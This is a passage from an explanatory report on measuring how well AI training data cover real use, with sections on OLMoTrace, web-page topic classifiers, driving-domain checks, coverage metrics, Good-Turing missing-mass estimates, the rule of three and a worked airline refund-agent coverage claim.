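### Tracing an answer to the training text

The same index can show which parts of a model's answer appear word for word in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. For one of these models, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training.

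OLMoTrace can find a match quickly because the suffixes are sorted. Suppose the corpus is the toy string and the model's answer is "abc". In the sorted list, "abc" would go between "abaca" and "aca", and no other suffix can match more of its beginning than these two neighbours do. "Abaca" shares two letters with it and "aca" shares one, so the longest match starting at the answer's first letter is "ab". OLMoTrace repeats this lookup for every starting position in the answer, all in parallel, and discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

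It then keeps the matches that are least likely to occur by chance, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Finally, it merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents by their relevance to the conversation. In a test with 98 conversations, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average, for answers of about 458 tokens.

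The documents are often only loosely related to the answer. A language model rated their relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.82 for the top document and 1.50 for the top five.

Even a relevant match doesn't show why the model gave its answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model solves a competition maths problem, and one line of its calculation appears word for word in the post-training data. The model may have memorised that line or learned the method from thousands of other problems. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is correct.

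*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgements. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. The decision's share is small partly because a decision takes few words, but the tool still shows little about the part an auditor would care about most.

Exact matching also misses paraphrases. Suppose the refund assistant writes "Your parcel arrived damaged, so you can have your money back", having learned this from an example that reads "We'll refund you because the item was broken on delivery". The two sentences share almost no phrases, so OLMoTrace wouldn't connect them.

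Renaming variables and functions in a piece of code can make its source harder for OLMoTrace to find. In an experiment described in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers changed these names and then searched for the original code. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points lower, because each changed name split the code into short fragments that many other documents also contained.

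### Sorting a corpus into categories

Tools that assign every web page to a category provide the closest thing to a coverage table for pre-training data. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts each page into one of 24 topics, such as health, politics or software, and one of 24 formats, such as news articles, tutorials or customer support pages, which gives 576 combinations.

They had a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, label 100,000 pages, and used most of these to train small classifiers. They then applied the classifiers to a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens. This is part of the result, together with the proportions that remain after a widely used filter, FineWeb-Edu, selects pages for their educational value:

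| | Category | Share of corpus | Share after filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% |
| Topic | Finance and business | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| Topic | Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| Format | Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% |
| Format | Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Format | Customer support | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Format | Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% |

Wettig and colleagues tested the classifiers only on pages where Llama was at least 75% confident, which excluded 14% of pages for topic and 21% for format. On the remaining pages, the classifiers agreed with Llama on 93.5% of topics and 91.8% of formats. The excluded pages presumably fit several categories or none, so accuracy on the whole corpus is probably lower. Llama's labels also changed for 2% to 3% of the pages it was confident about when the researchers reordered the categories and examples.

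The taxonomy has no category for pages that fit nowhere else. The closest are "spam and advertisements", which includes pages with no apparent purpose, and "truncated", which covers incomplete pages and makes up 0.9% of the corpus. Every other page is assigned to the best available category. In driving, de Gelder and colleagues learned about missing categories from moments that their catalogue did not describe, but a taxonomy that assigns every page to a category provides no such warning.

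A refund dispute has no category of its own either. A complaint about shoes would probably count as "fashion and beauty" and one about a phone as "hardware". Both might be in comment sections, alongside millions of pages about other things.

With such broad categories, almost any large corpus would have complete coverage. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent. If they were fully independent, even the rarest topic (1.1%) combined with the rarest format (0.4%) would contain about 9 million tokens, or thousands of pages. Real combinations can be rarer, but a threshold of 30 pages would still exclude very few.

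Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) divides its corpus much more finely. It labels 23.6 billion pages in 12 ways, including by subject, type of page, depth of reasoning and technical correctness. The subject labels narrow in steps like a library's, for example from science to mathematics to algebra. The pages fall into 14.1 million combinations of main labels.

These 14.1 million are only the combinations that occur in the data. Calculating coverage would also require the number of combinations that ought to occur, and nobody has decided which those are. Many possible combinations wouldn't describe meaningful situations, because some labels describe faults in how software extracted the text from the page.

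Finer labels are also less reliable. Essential AI had a large language model label about 105 million pages, then used a sample to train a much smaller model, which labelled all 23.6 billion pages. It compared the large model's labels with those from two other language models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.88 for broad subjects, 0.81 for fine ones and 0.64 for very fine ones. The small model's overall agreement was within 3% of the large model's. When Essential AI applied its labels to FineMath, a collection that other researchers had selected with their own mathematics classifier, only 62% of the documents were labelled mathematics, and much of the rest was physics and economics.

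Errors like these matter most in rare cells. Suppose that 100 pages in a million are about refund fraud, and that a classifier finds them all but also mislabels one in a thousand of the other pages as refund fraud. The cell would appear to contain about 1,100 pages, but only about 9% of them would belong there. An auditor would have to read a sample from each rare cell before trusting its count.

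Categories can help improve a corpus even if they can't show that it is complete. Wettig and colleagues searched for better proportions of topics and formats, which raised a small model's average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%. The best proportions depended heavily on the goal. For MMLU, a set of exam questions, their method increased science and technology from 4% of the data to 26%, while for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it reduced the share to 2%. It is therefore hard to say what the right proportions would be for a model that has to handle any request.

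### Checking data against a written domain

A developer with a written operational design domain (ODD) can ask more specifically whether each example lies inside it. In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum check driving data this way with language models that can interpret images. They tested the method on openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, whose documentation describes in plain language where it may not work properly.

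They turned this description into 11 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the road is an intersection. A model answers every question for every image, and an image is inside the ODD only if all 11 answers are favourable. The answers also show which conditions an image violates, so a developer could count the images that violate each one.

To check the models, the researchers first judged 1,500 images themselves. They judged 46% and 42% of the images sampled from comma.ai's own two datasets to be outside the ODD. These figures don't describe the datasets as a whole, because the researchers chose half the images from cases where versions of openpilot differed sharply on steering. Among images where the versions differed little, only 24% and 11% were outside. Including such images in training data isn't necessarily a mistake, since a car must also learn to recognise conditions it can't handle,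 as with the robotaxi and the closed ramps.

The models' answers compared with the researchers' as follows:

| Model | Correct answers to single questions | Images it placed inside the ODD | Share of these that were inside | Share of all inside images it found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 84.4% | 398 | 73.9% | 40% |
| Vicuna | 92.6% | 1,223 | 46.9% | 78% |
| Vicuna with tuned prompt | 94.2% | 1,170 | 56.1% | 89% |

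Vicuna answered over 92% of the questions correctly, yet choosing images at random would have been slightly better at finding those inside the ODD, because 49% of all the images were inside it. Most images show no snow, no intersection and no sharp curve, so a model can get most answers right by saying no. Each image also needs 11 correct answers, and if each answer were right 94.2% of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right for only about half the images. GPT-4V was more cautious and often gave no clear answer, which explains much of its low score on individual questions.

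The method still saved work. If a developer reviewed the 10% of failures that GPT-4V selected from one dataset, they would find 24.7% of the failures that occurred inside the ODD. Hildebrandt and colleagues describe this as a 147% gain in efficiency over reviewing images in random order, but the developer would miss the other three-quarters. These models are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) proposes using such models to monitor conditions from the car's own sensors as it drives.

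Better models won't fix a vague description. The researchers had to agree on what counted as a "sharp" curve before they could label the images consistently. One image showed a hiking trail, where nobody would want openpilot to drive, but it fell inside the operational design domain (ODD) because the written description listed conditions to avoid and hiking trails weren't among them.

The shop could use the same approach to sort its conversations into the 288 cells of its refund domain. A model would answer five questions about each conversation, such as what type of request it is and how the order lookup ended. If the model answered each question with 94.2% accuracy and its errors were independent, about 74% of conversations would end up in the right cell. That could be good enough to find large gaps, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that a rare cell had exactly 30 examples.

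### What the tools leave out

Topic labels and word counts reveal little about sequences of actions, which matter most for agents. Suppose that in a training example, a refund assistant's payment request times out. In one version, the assistant checks whether the payment went through before trying again. In another, it immediately submits the payment again. Both versions would be labeled "customer support" and contain nearly the same words, but they demonstrate opposite ways to handle the timeout. Sorting them correctly would require questions about the order of events, which are more like the scenarios driving engineers use than a list of topics.

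Counting examples also doesn't show how much a model learned from them. Merullo and colleagues' results for constellations illustrate this, as do Kutasov and colleagues' results for safety training.

The biggest obstacle is access to the data. Every tool described so far except documentation requires it, and most leading developers don't publish their data. *Essential-Web v1.0* states that even developers who release their models' weights rarely disclose what their training data contained. The public summaries that the EU requires are too coarse to replace the data. Outsiders therefore depend on the developer to run the tools for them, unless the developer can prove something about the data without revealing the data.

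A public web crawl can be a misleading substitute for a developer's training corpus, because developers filter what they collect. In Wettig and colleagues' corpus, the educational filter nearly quadrupled the share of science and technology and cut that of entertainment by four-fifths. An outsider who knew that a developer started with the same crawl would still not know which text the model was trained on.

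### Coverage measured on the tests

Software engineers have developed other measures called "coverage" that don't require access to the training data. They measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a model or a specification, so even a perfect score would not show that the training data cover anything.

Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017 with a tool called DeepXplore, is the oldest of these for neural networks. It imitates code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing. A neuron counts as covered if its output reaches a threshold $t$ for at least one test input. With $U$ as the set of neurons, $T$ as the set of tests and $a_u(x)$ as the output of neuron $u$ for input $x$,

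$$\text{neuron coverage}(T) = \frac{|\{u \in U : \max_{x \in T} a_u(x) \ge t\}|}{|U|}$$

This formula resembles the one for dataset coverage, but it counts parts of the model instead of situations in the world. If tests activate 900 of 1,000 neurons, coverage is 90%, though we can't tell from that figure which situations the tests included.

Some later versions do use the training data, but only to measure the tests. They record each neuron's output range on the training data and check how much of that range the tests reach. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *RACC* that doing this for a large language model would take far too much computation.

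Several researchers have criticised neuron coverage because some versions have little relation to model quality. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such measures on five language models. If high coverage helped to reveal errors, adding inputs that cause mistakes should raise it much more than adding inputs with random noise. The difference was only 0.32%, so coverage seems to have risen mainly because the inputs were new.

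The measures were better at tracking variety. Coverage rose with the diversity of the test inputs in 26 of 33 set-ups and with the number of categories represented in 30. Using coverage to guide test creation produced slightly more inputs that caused model errors (4.56% more according to the abstract, 3.35% according to the introduction). Ren and colleagues conclude that the measures are useful for assessing simple diversity but largely ineffective for finding errors.

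Wei and colleagues try to measure only what matters for safety. They give a model a small set of harmful prompts, called the calibration set, and look for the main directions in which its internal activity varies. They treat each direction as a safety concept. If $h(x)$ is the model's internal activity for prompt $x$, $\mu_0$ is the average over the calibration set and $v_j$ is one of the directions, then the strength of concept $j$ in the prompt is

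$$f_j(x) = v_j^{\top}\bigl(h(x) - \mu_0\bigr)$$

Six scores then measure how well a set of test prompts covers these concepts, separately and in combination. In experiments, the scores rose with varied attempts to get around safety training but were insensitive to harmless prompts and repeated versions of the same attack. The older neuron measures did not make this distinction.

This suits safety testing better, but the calibration set now determines the reference domain. If it contains no prompts about refund fraud, the method may find no direction for refund fraud, and tests could then get a high score without including any such prompts. The directions also come from a statistical procedure, so they may not correspond to kinds of harm that a person would recognise.

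*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference domain from the user's request. It studies programs that a language model writes from a description in ordinary language. In one example, the description asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from $n$ to $m$, rounds the result and converts it to binary, or returns −1 if $n$ is greater than $m$. The paper splits this description into three requirements and calculates the share of them that the tests cover.

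A test counts as covering a requirement if a language model gives the test a higher probability when its attention is steered towards that requirement. In the example, two tests with ordinary numbers cover the first two requirements, and a test with $n = 7$ and $m = 5$ covers the third. Without the third test, prompt coverage would be 67%, but ordinary code coverage could miss the gap. If the program's author forgot the rule about −1, the first two tests would still run every line of the program, so code coverage would be 100%.

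On two collections of programming problems, tests written to increase prompt coverage found 49% and 57% of the faults, missing about half, while tests written to increase code coverage found 18% and 24%.

The shop could adapt this idea to its assistant by treating each rule in the system prompt as a requirement and checking that at least one test conversation concerns it. Tambon and colleagues tested only generated code, so nobody knows how well their method would work on conversations. The method would also check only the rules the shop had written down. If those rules never mentioned customers who miss the deadline because they are in hospital, the tests could cover every rule without including such a customer.

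## How can one estimate what the data have missed?

A developer who can't list every type of situation can still estimate how often new types will appear. The estimate is based on the rarest types already in the data, and the developer doesn't need to list the missing types or guess how many there are. But the observations must resemble random samples of actual use, and training data seldom do.

### Types seen exactly once

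*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) introduces the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws balls one at a time, puts each one back, and wants to know the missing mass, which is the probability that the next ball will have a colour that hasn't come up yet.

The missing colours are out of sight, but the person can take one ball from the record and check whether its colour would have been new, given all the others. It would have been new only if no other ball in the record has that colour. Repeating the check for every ball gives the share of draws that would have been surprises. This is the number of colours seen exactly once, $\Phi_1$, divided by the number of draws, $n$:

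$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the approach while trying to break the Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

A little algebra shows why it works. If colour $x$ has probability $p_x$, the chance that it comes up exactly once in $n$ draws is $n\,p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ draws could be the one. Adding this up over all colours and dividing by $n$ gives

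$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Phi_1]}{n} = \sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$$

Each term on the right is the probability that colour $x$ is missed in the first $n-1$ draws and then drawn in the next one. The sum is therefore the expected missing mass after $n-1$ draws. One more draw hardly changes it, so the estimate is nearly right on average, whatever the colours and their probabilities. Lee and Böhme bound the average error by $2/(n+1)$, which is 0.002 percentage points for 100,000 draws.

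Suppose the developer of a chatbot sorts 100,000 logged requests into types and finds 1,200 types with exactly one request each. The estimated missing mass is 1.2%. If the chatbot receives a million requests a day, about 12,000 of them will belong to types absent from the log.

Chance can still make a single estimate too high or too low. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) bounds the worst-case average squared error at about $0.618/n$, so the typical error for this log is at most 0.25 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 1.2% from 5%. For very small values, the relative error matters more, and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a proof that for some distributions the relative error may never shrink to zero, however large the sample. For example, if the log contained no type seen exactly once, the estimate would be zero, although some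 very rare type could easily be missing.

The estimate is also unstable in small samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers fall into six groups by meaning, and three groups contain a single answer, so the estimated missing mass is 3/15, or 20%. If one of those three answers had fallen into one of the larger groups, the estimate would have dropped to 13%. The paper proposes moving the estimate towards 50% when one-off answers dominate the sample. In this example the estimate moves only to 20.4%, and in the paper's synthetic tests the adjusted estimate did about as well as the original. Collecting more answers would probably help more.

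Missing mass doesn't show how many new types to expect. For this there is a related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, which Vipulanandan and colleagues also use. If $\Phi_k$ is the number of types seen exactly $k$ times and the next batch is $t$ times as large as the log, the expected number of new types is

$$\hat{U} = t\,\Phi_1 - t^2\,\Phi_2 + t^3\,\Phi_3 - \dots$$

Suppose 500 types in the log have two requests and 300 have three. For the next 10,000 requests, $t$ is 0.1 and the formula gives $120 - 5 + 0.3$, or about 115 new types. For a full day of a million requests, $t$ is 10 and the terms become 12,000, −50,000 and 300,000, so the formula gives no useful estimate. It works well only when the new batch is no larger than the log. The developer can estimate that 12,000 requests a day will be of types missing from the log, but not how many types those are or whether any is dangerous.

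### From the log to the training data

These calculations describe gaps in a log of real use, not in the training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies Good-Turing to the training data of language models, but its theorems assume that the data are independent draws from a single distribution, whereas developers select, filter and deduplicate their data. Copying documents or removing duplicates doesn't change what a corpus leaves out, but it can change the estimate. If each distinct document is treated as a type, the estimate would be zero if a developer copied every document once, because nothing would appear exactly once, and 100% if it removed all duplicates, because everything would.

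A more direct method is to draw a random sample of recent requests and check whether each one's type appears in the training data. If the shop with the refund assistant checked 1,000 requests and found 25 whose type was absent from its training conversations, the missing mass of those conversations would be about 2.5%. This works no matter how the shop chose its training data, because only the requests have to be sampled randomly. But it requires access to both the requests and the training data.

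### How long until a rare type appears?

One can also calculate how many observations it would take to see a type of a given rarity. A type with probability $p$ fails to appear in $n$ independent observations with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing the type at least once, $(1-p)^n$ must be no more than 5%. If the type makes up one observation in 10,000, that takes about 30,000 observations.

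With a hundred such types, 30,000 observations would still leave each type with a 5% chance of being absent. On average five would be missing, and the chance of having seen them all would be only about 0.6%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 76,000 observations. A 95% chance of collecting at least 30 examples of just one of these types takes about 395,000.

Driving researchers use this calculation to decide whether they have recorded enough traffic. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied it to highD, the drone recordings of German motorways that de Gelder and colleagues also used. They trained a neural network to compress each three-second scene and assign it to the most similar of a fixed number of representative scenes, which served as the categories instead of a scenario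 catalogue written by hand. They trained it on 9,841 scenes and made three catalogues, with 64, 128 and 253 categories in use.

They then added an imaginary category with a chosen probability, reduced the others slightly to make room, and simulated random draws until every category had appeared. The following numbers of scenes were enough in 95% of the simulations:

| Categories found | Imaginary category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
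|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

By this test, 9,841 scenes are plenty for the smallest catalogue if the developer cares about categories as rare as 1 in 1,000. For the catalogue with 128 categories, they are less than a third of the number required, even though the recordings are the same. A category containing just one of the 9,841 scenes would take about 29,500 draws to find again with 95% confidence, so the larger requirement probably comes from a category that small.

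It is hard to say which catalogue is right. With more categories, the scenes within each were more alike, but the network didn't get better at predicting whether a car would change lanes. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that no reliable measure yet exists for choosing the number of categories. The earlier study by Hauer and colleagues that proposed the method suggested that this number hardly matters. That holds when the imaginary category is much rarer than all the real ones, as in the last column, where the imaginary category determines almost the whole result.

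Roßberg and colleagues infer that a dataset of the calculated size contains, with 95% confidence, every category more common than the imaginary one. This inference is too strong, because they added only one imaginary category. If a hundred were missing, the calculation with 76,000 observations would apply. They had also balanced the data to make staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right about equally common, so the category frequencies don't match those on the road. The network also assigns every scene to the nearest existing category, even a car driving between cones, just as Wettig and colleagues' classifiers put every web page under one of their 24 topics. The calculation shows how much data to collect, but someone still has to recognise a new category when it appears.

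### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The same equation gives a limit on failures. If a system has handled $n$ independent cases without failing, any failure rate $p$ for which $(1-p)^n$ is below 5% is hard to believe. Solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three. After 300 faultless runs, the failure rate is probably below 1%, which agrees with the 299 runs per cell calculated earlier for the shop's agent. The rule also works for missing types. If the shop checks 1,000 random requests and finds every type in its training data, the missing mass is probably below 0.3%.

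An advantage of counting failures is that nobody has to define any types. New situations enter the count as often as they occur in use, whether or not anyone recognises them as new. The drawback is the number of cases required when failures are rare, which Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out for automated cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. To compare a car with these rates at 95% confidence, a developer would need the following distances:

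| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

In the last row, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Young (2020) objects in *Automated Driving System Safety* that the models behind such estimates of billions of miles use a bell-shaped distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with the exact formula. A single death would raise that figure to about 435 million.

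A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock knew of no fleet that large, and they concluded that developers couldn't "drive their way to safety". A fleet of 3,900 cars, about the number in Waymo's recall over construction zones, could cover the same distance in four months at that speed.

The bigger problem now may be that the car doesn't stay the same for four months. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, points out that every software update and every change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. If the software changed each week and the developer could count only that week's driving, 3,900 cars would cover at most 16 million miles per version. After a week without a death, one could conclude from the rule of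 three only that the rate was below about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 17 times the human rate.

Ladkin (2025) replied in the same discussion that nothing about the 2016 calculation is dated, and that two aerospace studies had reached the same conclusion almost 25 years earlier. Strigini (2025) called the argument sound inference, assuming that neither the system nor its use changes. I think Ladkin is right about the arithmetic, but Koopman's objection determines how many miles a developer may include in the calculation. Treating every small update as a new car is too strict, but adding up miles across all versions assumes that no update made the car worse.

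### The operational profile

All these rates depend on how people use the system. An assistant that handles English requests well and Turkish ones badly will fail more often in a shop with more Turkish customers, even though the assistant is the same. Reliability engineers therefore use the operational profile to weight each type of request. If a share $w_j$ of requests is of type $j$ and the system succeeds at that type with probability $\theta_j$, its overall success rate is

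$$p = \sum_j w_j\,\theta_j$$

In November 2025, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues built a method on this formula in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. The method estimates the probability that a language model will complete a given number of future tasks without failing. It uses test results in one programming language to inform the estimate for another, because the two probably draw on the same skills, but it treats coding and reading comprehension as independent.

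Like the Bayesian method for comparing a driving dataset with the road, this one lets the assessor try a range of prior estimates and reports a range of answers, an approach known as imprecise probability. The paper's example is a coin that lands heads three times in ten flips. A prior acts like a set of imaginary earlier flips. With two imaginary heads and two imaginary tails, the estimated probability of heads is 5/14, or 36%. If the assessor allows anything from one to three of each, the estimate ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or 29% to 43%. (The paper gives 31% to 38%, which doesn't match its own priors.) With more real flips, the choice of prior matters less and the range narrows.

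The choice of profile can matter much more. GPT-4o answered 91% of one set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly but only 55% of a set of school reading comprehension questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. If the school questions make up a tenth of use, the weighted averages are 87% for GPT-4o and 89% for Sonnet. If they make up nine-tenths, the averages are 59% and 85%. A buyer who didn't know the mix could think the two models were nearly equal.

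Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues didn't know the real mix either. They set the weights in proportion to the sizes of four public test sets, so coding counted for 15% and reading for 85%. They say they did this to demonstrate the method and that such stand-ins aren't suitable for real deployments. Their results also need some caution, because by their own scores and weights GPT-4o should succeed at about 68% of tasks, but they report at least 80% for every model. The method excludes agents and long conversations with memory, where one task affects the next.

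They mention two possible sources of real profiles: a 2025 OpenAI report on how people use ChatGPT, and Clio, an Anthropic system that compiles statistics on conversations while protecting privacy. Studies like these could supply the weights for common kinds of request, such as coding or help with writing. They are much less likely to help estimate missing mass, because the estimate depends on the types that appear exactly once. There is good reason for a privacy-protecting system to hide those, since a request that only one person has made could identify that person. But the developer has the full logs and could publish the number of such types without the requests themselves.

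A usage study of one chatbot also isn't a profile for another company's product. The shop would learn little about refund disputes from the share of ChatGPT users who want help with an essay. Even a few weeks of its own logs would be a better source.

### What can make the estimates wrong

A Good-Turing estimate depends heavily on how finely one divides requests into types. None of the 12 cells in the shop's original table contains exactly one conversation, so treating its 1,193 conversations as a log gives a missing mass of zero, even though one cell, Turkish customers with a duplicate charge, is empty. If the shop instead counted every distinct wording as a type, nearly every conversation would be unique, and the estimate would be close to 100%. A sensible division lies in between and separates requests that call for different responses, but two people could reasonably draw it differently,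 so a single percentage means little without the rule for sorting requests into types.

Sorting errors also affect the estimate. If a classifier wrongly assigned each of 500 of the 100,000 logged requests to its own type, 500 of the 1,200 types seen once would be false, and the corrected estimate would be 0.7% instead of 1.2%. An auditor can check for such errors by reading a sample of those 1,200 requests, which is much less work than checking the whole log.

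Observations also have to be independent. A customer who gets a poor answer may send the same odd request three times. Its type then no longer counts as seen once, although only one customer has needed it, and the missing mass looks smaller than it is. Using one request per customer would reduce the problem. Recordings of traffic have the same weakness, since neighbouring moments of one journey are nearly identical.

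People also change what they ask. Once a model becomes good at a task, users bring it harder versions and related tasks that they wouldn't have tried before. The log from the older, weaker model contains few of these. Similarly, if the shop started selling subscriptions and 5% of the next month's requests were about them, at least 5% of requests would be of new types, whatever the estimate from the previous month's log. A developer can test for such changes by making an estimate from one month's log, then measuring the share of the next month's requests that are of types missing from that log. If the estimate was 1.2% and the measured share is 4%, use is changing too fast for the estimate to be reliable.

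None of these corrections helps against someone who is looking for a gap. The calculations assume that requests arrive at random, so a gap with a probability of one in a million seems negligible. A thief who discovers that the refund assistant mishandles one unusual kind of request will send that kind every time, and may tell others. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep security separate from reliability because analysing security requires assumptions about what an attacker knows and wants. The shop would learn more about deliberate attacks by paying skilled testers to search for gaps and recording how long each one took to find.

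## What would a verifiable coverage claim look like?

A coverage claim is verifiable if someone who distrusts the developer can repeat the count behind it, in full or on a random part, and get the same figure. The claim "Our training data cover refunds" is not verifiable, because nobody could say what would make it false.

Suppose an airline trains an agent that answers refund requests, looks up bookings and pays money back. Its claim about the training data would need nine parts:

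| Part of the claim | The airline's entry |
|---|---|
| Reference domain, and who chose it | Refund requests from passengers. The refunds team drafted the list, and a consumer organisation amended it before anyone counted the data |
| Dimensions and cells | 8 request types, 6 fare classes, 4 payment states, 5 languages and 3 tool states, with a reason for every combination left out |
| Rule for "enough" | 30 conversations per cell, from different customers, each checked by a person |
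| Dataset and version | Fine-tuning data, version 4. No claim about the pre-training data |
| Share filled, and the gaps | 2,052 of 2,160 cells (95%), with a list of the other 108 |
| Estimate of what lies outside the list | 60 of 4,000 randomly drawn recent requests (1.5%) fitted no cell |
| Behaviour inside the domain | Number of tests and failures in each cell |
| Detection of departures | A classifier passes requests that fit no cell to staff. It caught 180 of 200 planted examples |
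| Events that void the claim | A new model, language, fare class, refund rule or tool, or more than 3% of requests outside the list |

### Counting the airline's cells

The five dimensions give $8 \times 6 \times 4 \times 5 \times 3 = 2{,}880$ cells. The airline excludes eight of the 32 pairs of request type and payment state because it considers them impossible, such as a duplicate charge on an unpaid booking. Each pair covers $6 \times 5 \times 3 = 90$ cells, so excluding eight removes 720 cells and leaves 2,160.

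The consumer organisation should examine these exclusions closely. A confused customer or a thief can complain about a duplicate charge on an unpaid booking, even though no such charge can exist, and the agent then has to refuse. If the 720 cells stayed in the domain and the data had no examples of them, coverage would be 71%.

The 95% figure also weights every cell equally, so the list of gaps matters. If all 108 gaps were Turkish conversations in which the payment tool times out, three-quarters of the 144 cells of that kind would be gaps.

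Full coverage at 30 examples per cell requires 64,800 checked conversations. At two minutes each, checking them would take 2,160 hours, or a little over a year of full-time work for one person.

Testing takes far more work. By the rule of three, the airline would need 300 tests without a failure in each cell, or 648,000 in all, to show with 95% confidence that each cell's failure rate is below 1%. That confidence applies to each cell separately, so if the agent failed exactly 1% of the time everywhere, about 106 cells would still pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all the cells at once, the airline would need about 1,060 tests without a failure in each, or 2.3 million in all. Even an agent that failed only once in 1,000 tasks would have at least one failure in about 560 of the cells after 300 tests each, and the airline would have to test those cells further.

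A more realistic plan is to concentrate the tests where mistakes would do the most harm. With about 100,000 tests, the airline could run 300 in each of the 200 riskiest cells and 20 in each of the others. Twenty tests without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 14%, so the airline should publish the number of tests for each cell along with the result.

The entries for requests outside the list can be combined to estimate how many such requests go unnoticed. If 1.5% of all requests fit no cell and the classifier misses a tenth of those, then in every 10,000 requests the agent will handle about 15 that are outside its domain without anyone noticing. This assumes that the planted examples resemble real requests outside the list, which an auditor can check by comparing them with the 60 from the sample.

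The last entry states when the claim stops being valid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says auditors should state the conditions under which their findings hold and withdraw the findings automatically when a key assumption fails. For example, if the airline added a sixth language, that would add 432 cells, and coverage would fall to 79% until the airline collected data for them.

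### How the same data can give different figures

Two honest teams could draw the airline's cells differently. One might merge the six fare classes into two groups, three refundable and three non-refundable, because the refund rules depend only on that distinction. That leaves 720 cells, and a merged cell passes if any of its three original cells did. Coverage would be 100% unless all three original cells in a merged cell were gaps.

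Another team might add whether the customer has attached a document, because attachments can contain misleading instructions. This doubles the number of cells to 4,320. If no training conversation includes an attachment, coverage is 47.5%.

Both teams have a good reason, and the dataset is the same. Their figures are useful for tracking each team's progress against a fixed list, but not for comparing the teams.

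*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the road-vehicle standard to an example of software that detects road signs. Six features, including rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign, have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Hawkins requires images of "each viable combination" but doesn't list the viable ones. If all were viable, one image of each combination for each of the 43 classes of sign would take 74,304 images, more than the dataset's total of about 52,000.

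The developers in this example find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. They also find too few images of signs that warn of particular wild animals, and merge these signs into one class. Merging is sensible if the car should respond to all of these signs in the same way, but it lowers the number of gaps counted without adding any images.

A developer who only wanted a better figure could make the same kinds of change for bad reasons. For the airline, the results would be as follows:

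| What the airline does | Cells filled | Cells counted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,052 | 2,160 | 95.0% |
| Splits English into British, American and Indian English | 2,916 | 3,024 | 96.4% |
| Declares the 108 gaps impossible | 2,052 | 2,052 | 100% |
| Merges the fare classes | 720 | 720 | 100% |
| Fills each gap with 30 paraphrases of one invented conversation | 2,160 | 2,160 | 100% |

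(Splitting English works only if the airline has plenty of English data, so that all the new cells pass.)

Paraphrasing is probably the easiest trick, since a language model could write the 3,240 conversations in an afternoon. The airline's rule that examples must come from different customers prevents this, but it also excludes good synthetic examples of rare events. The airline could compromise by reporting real and synthetic examples separately.

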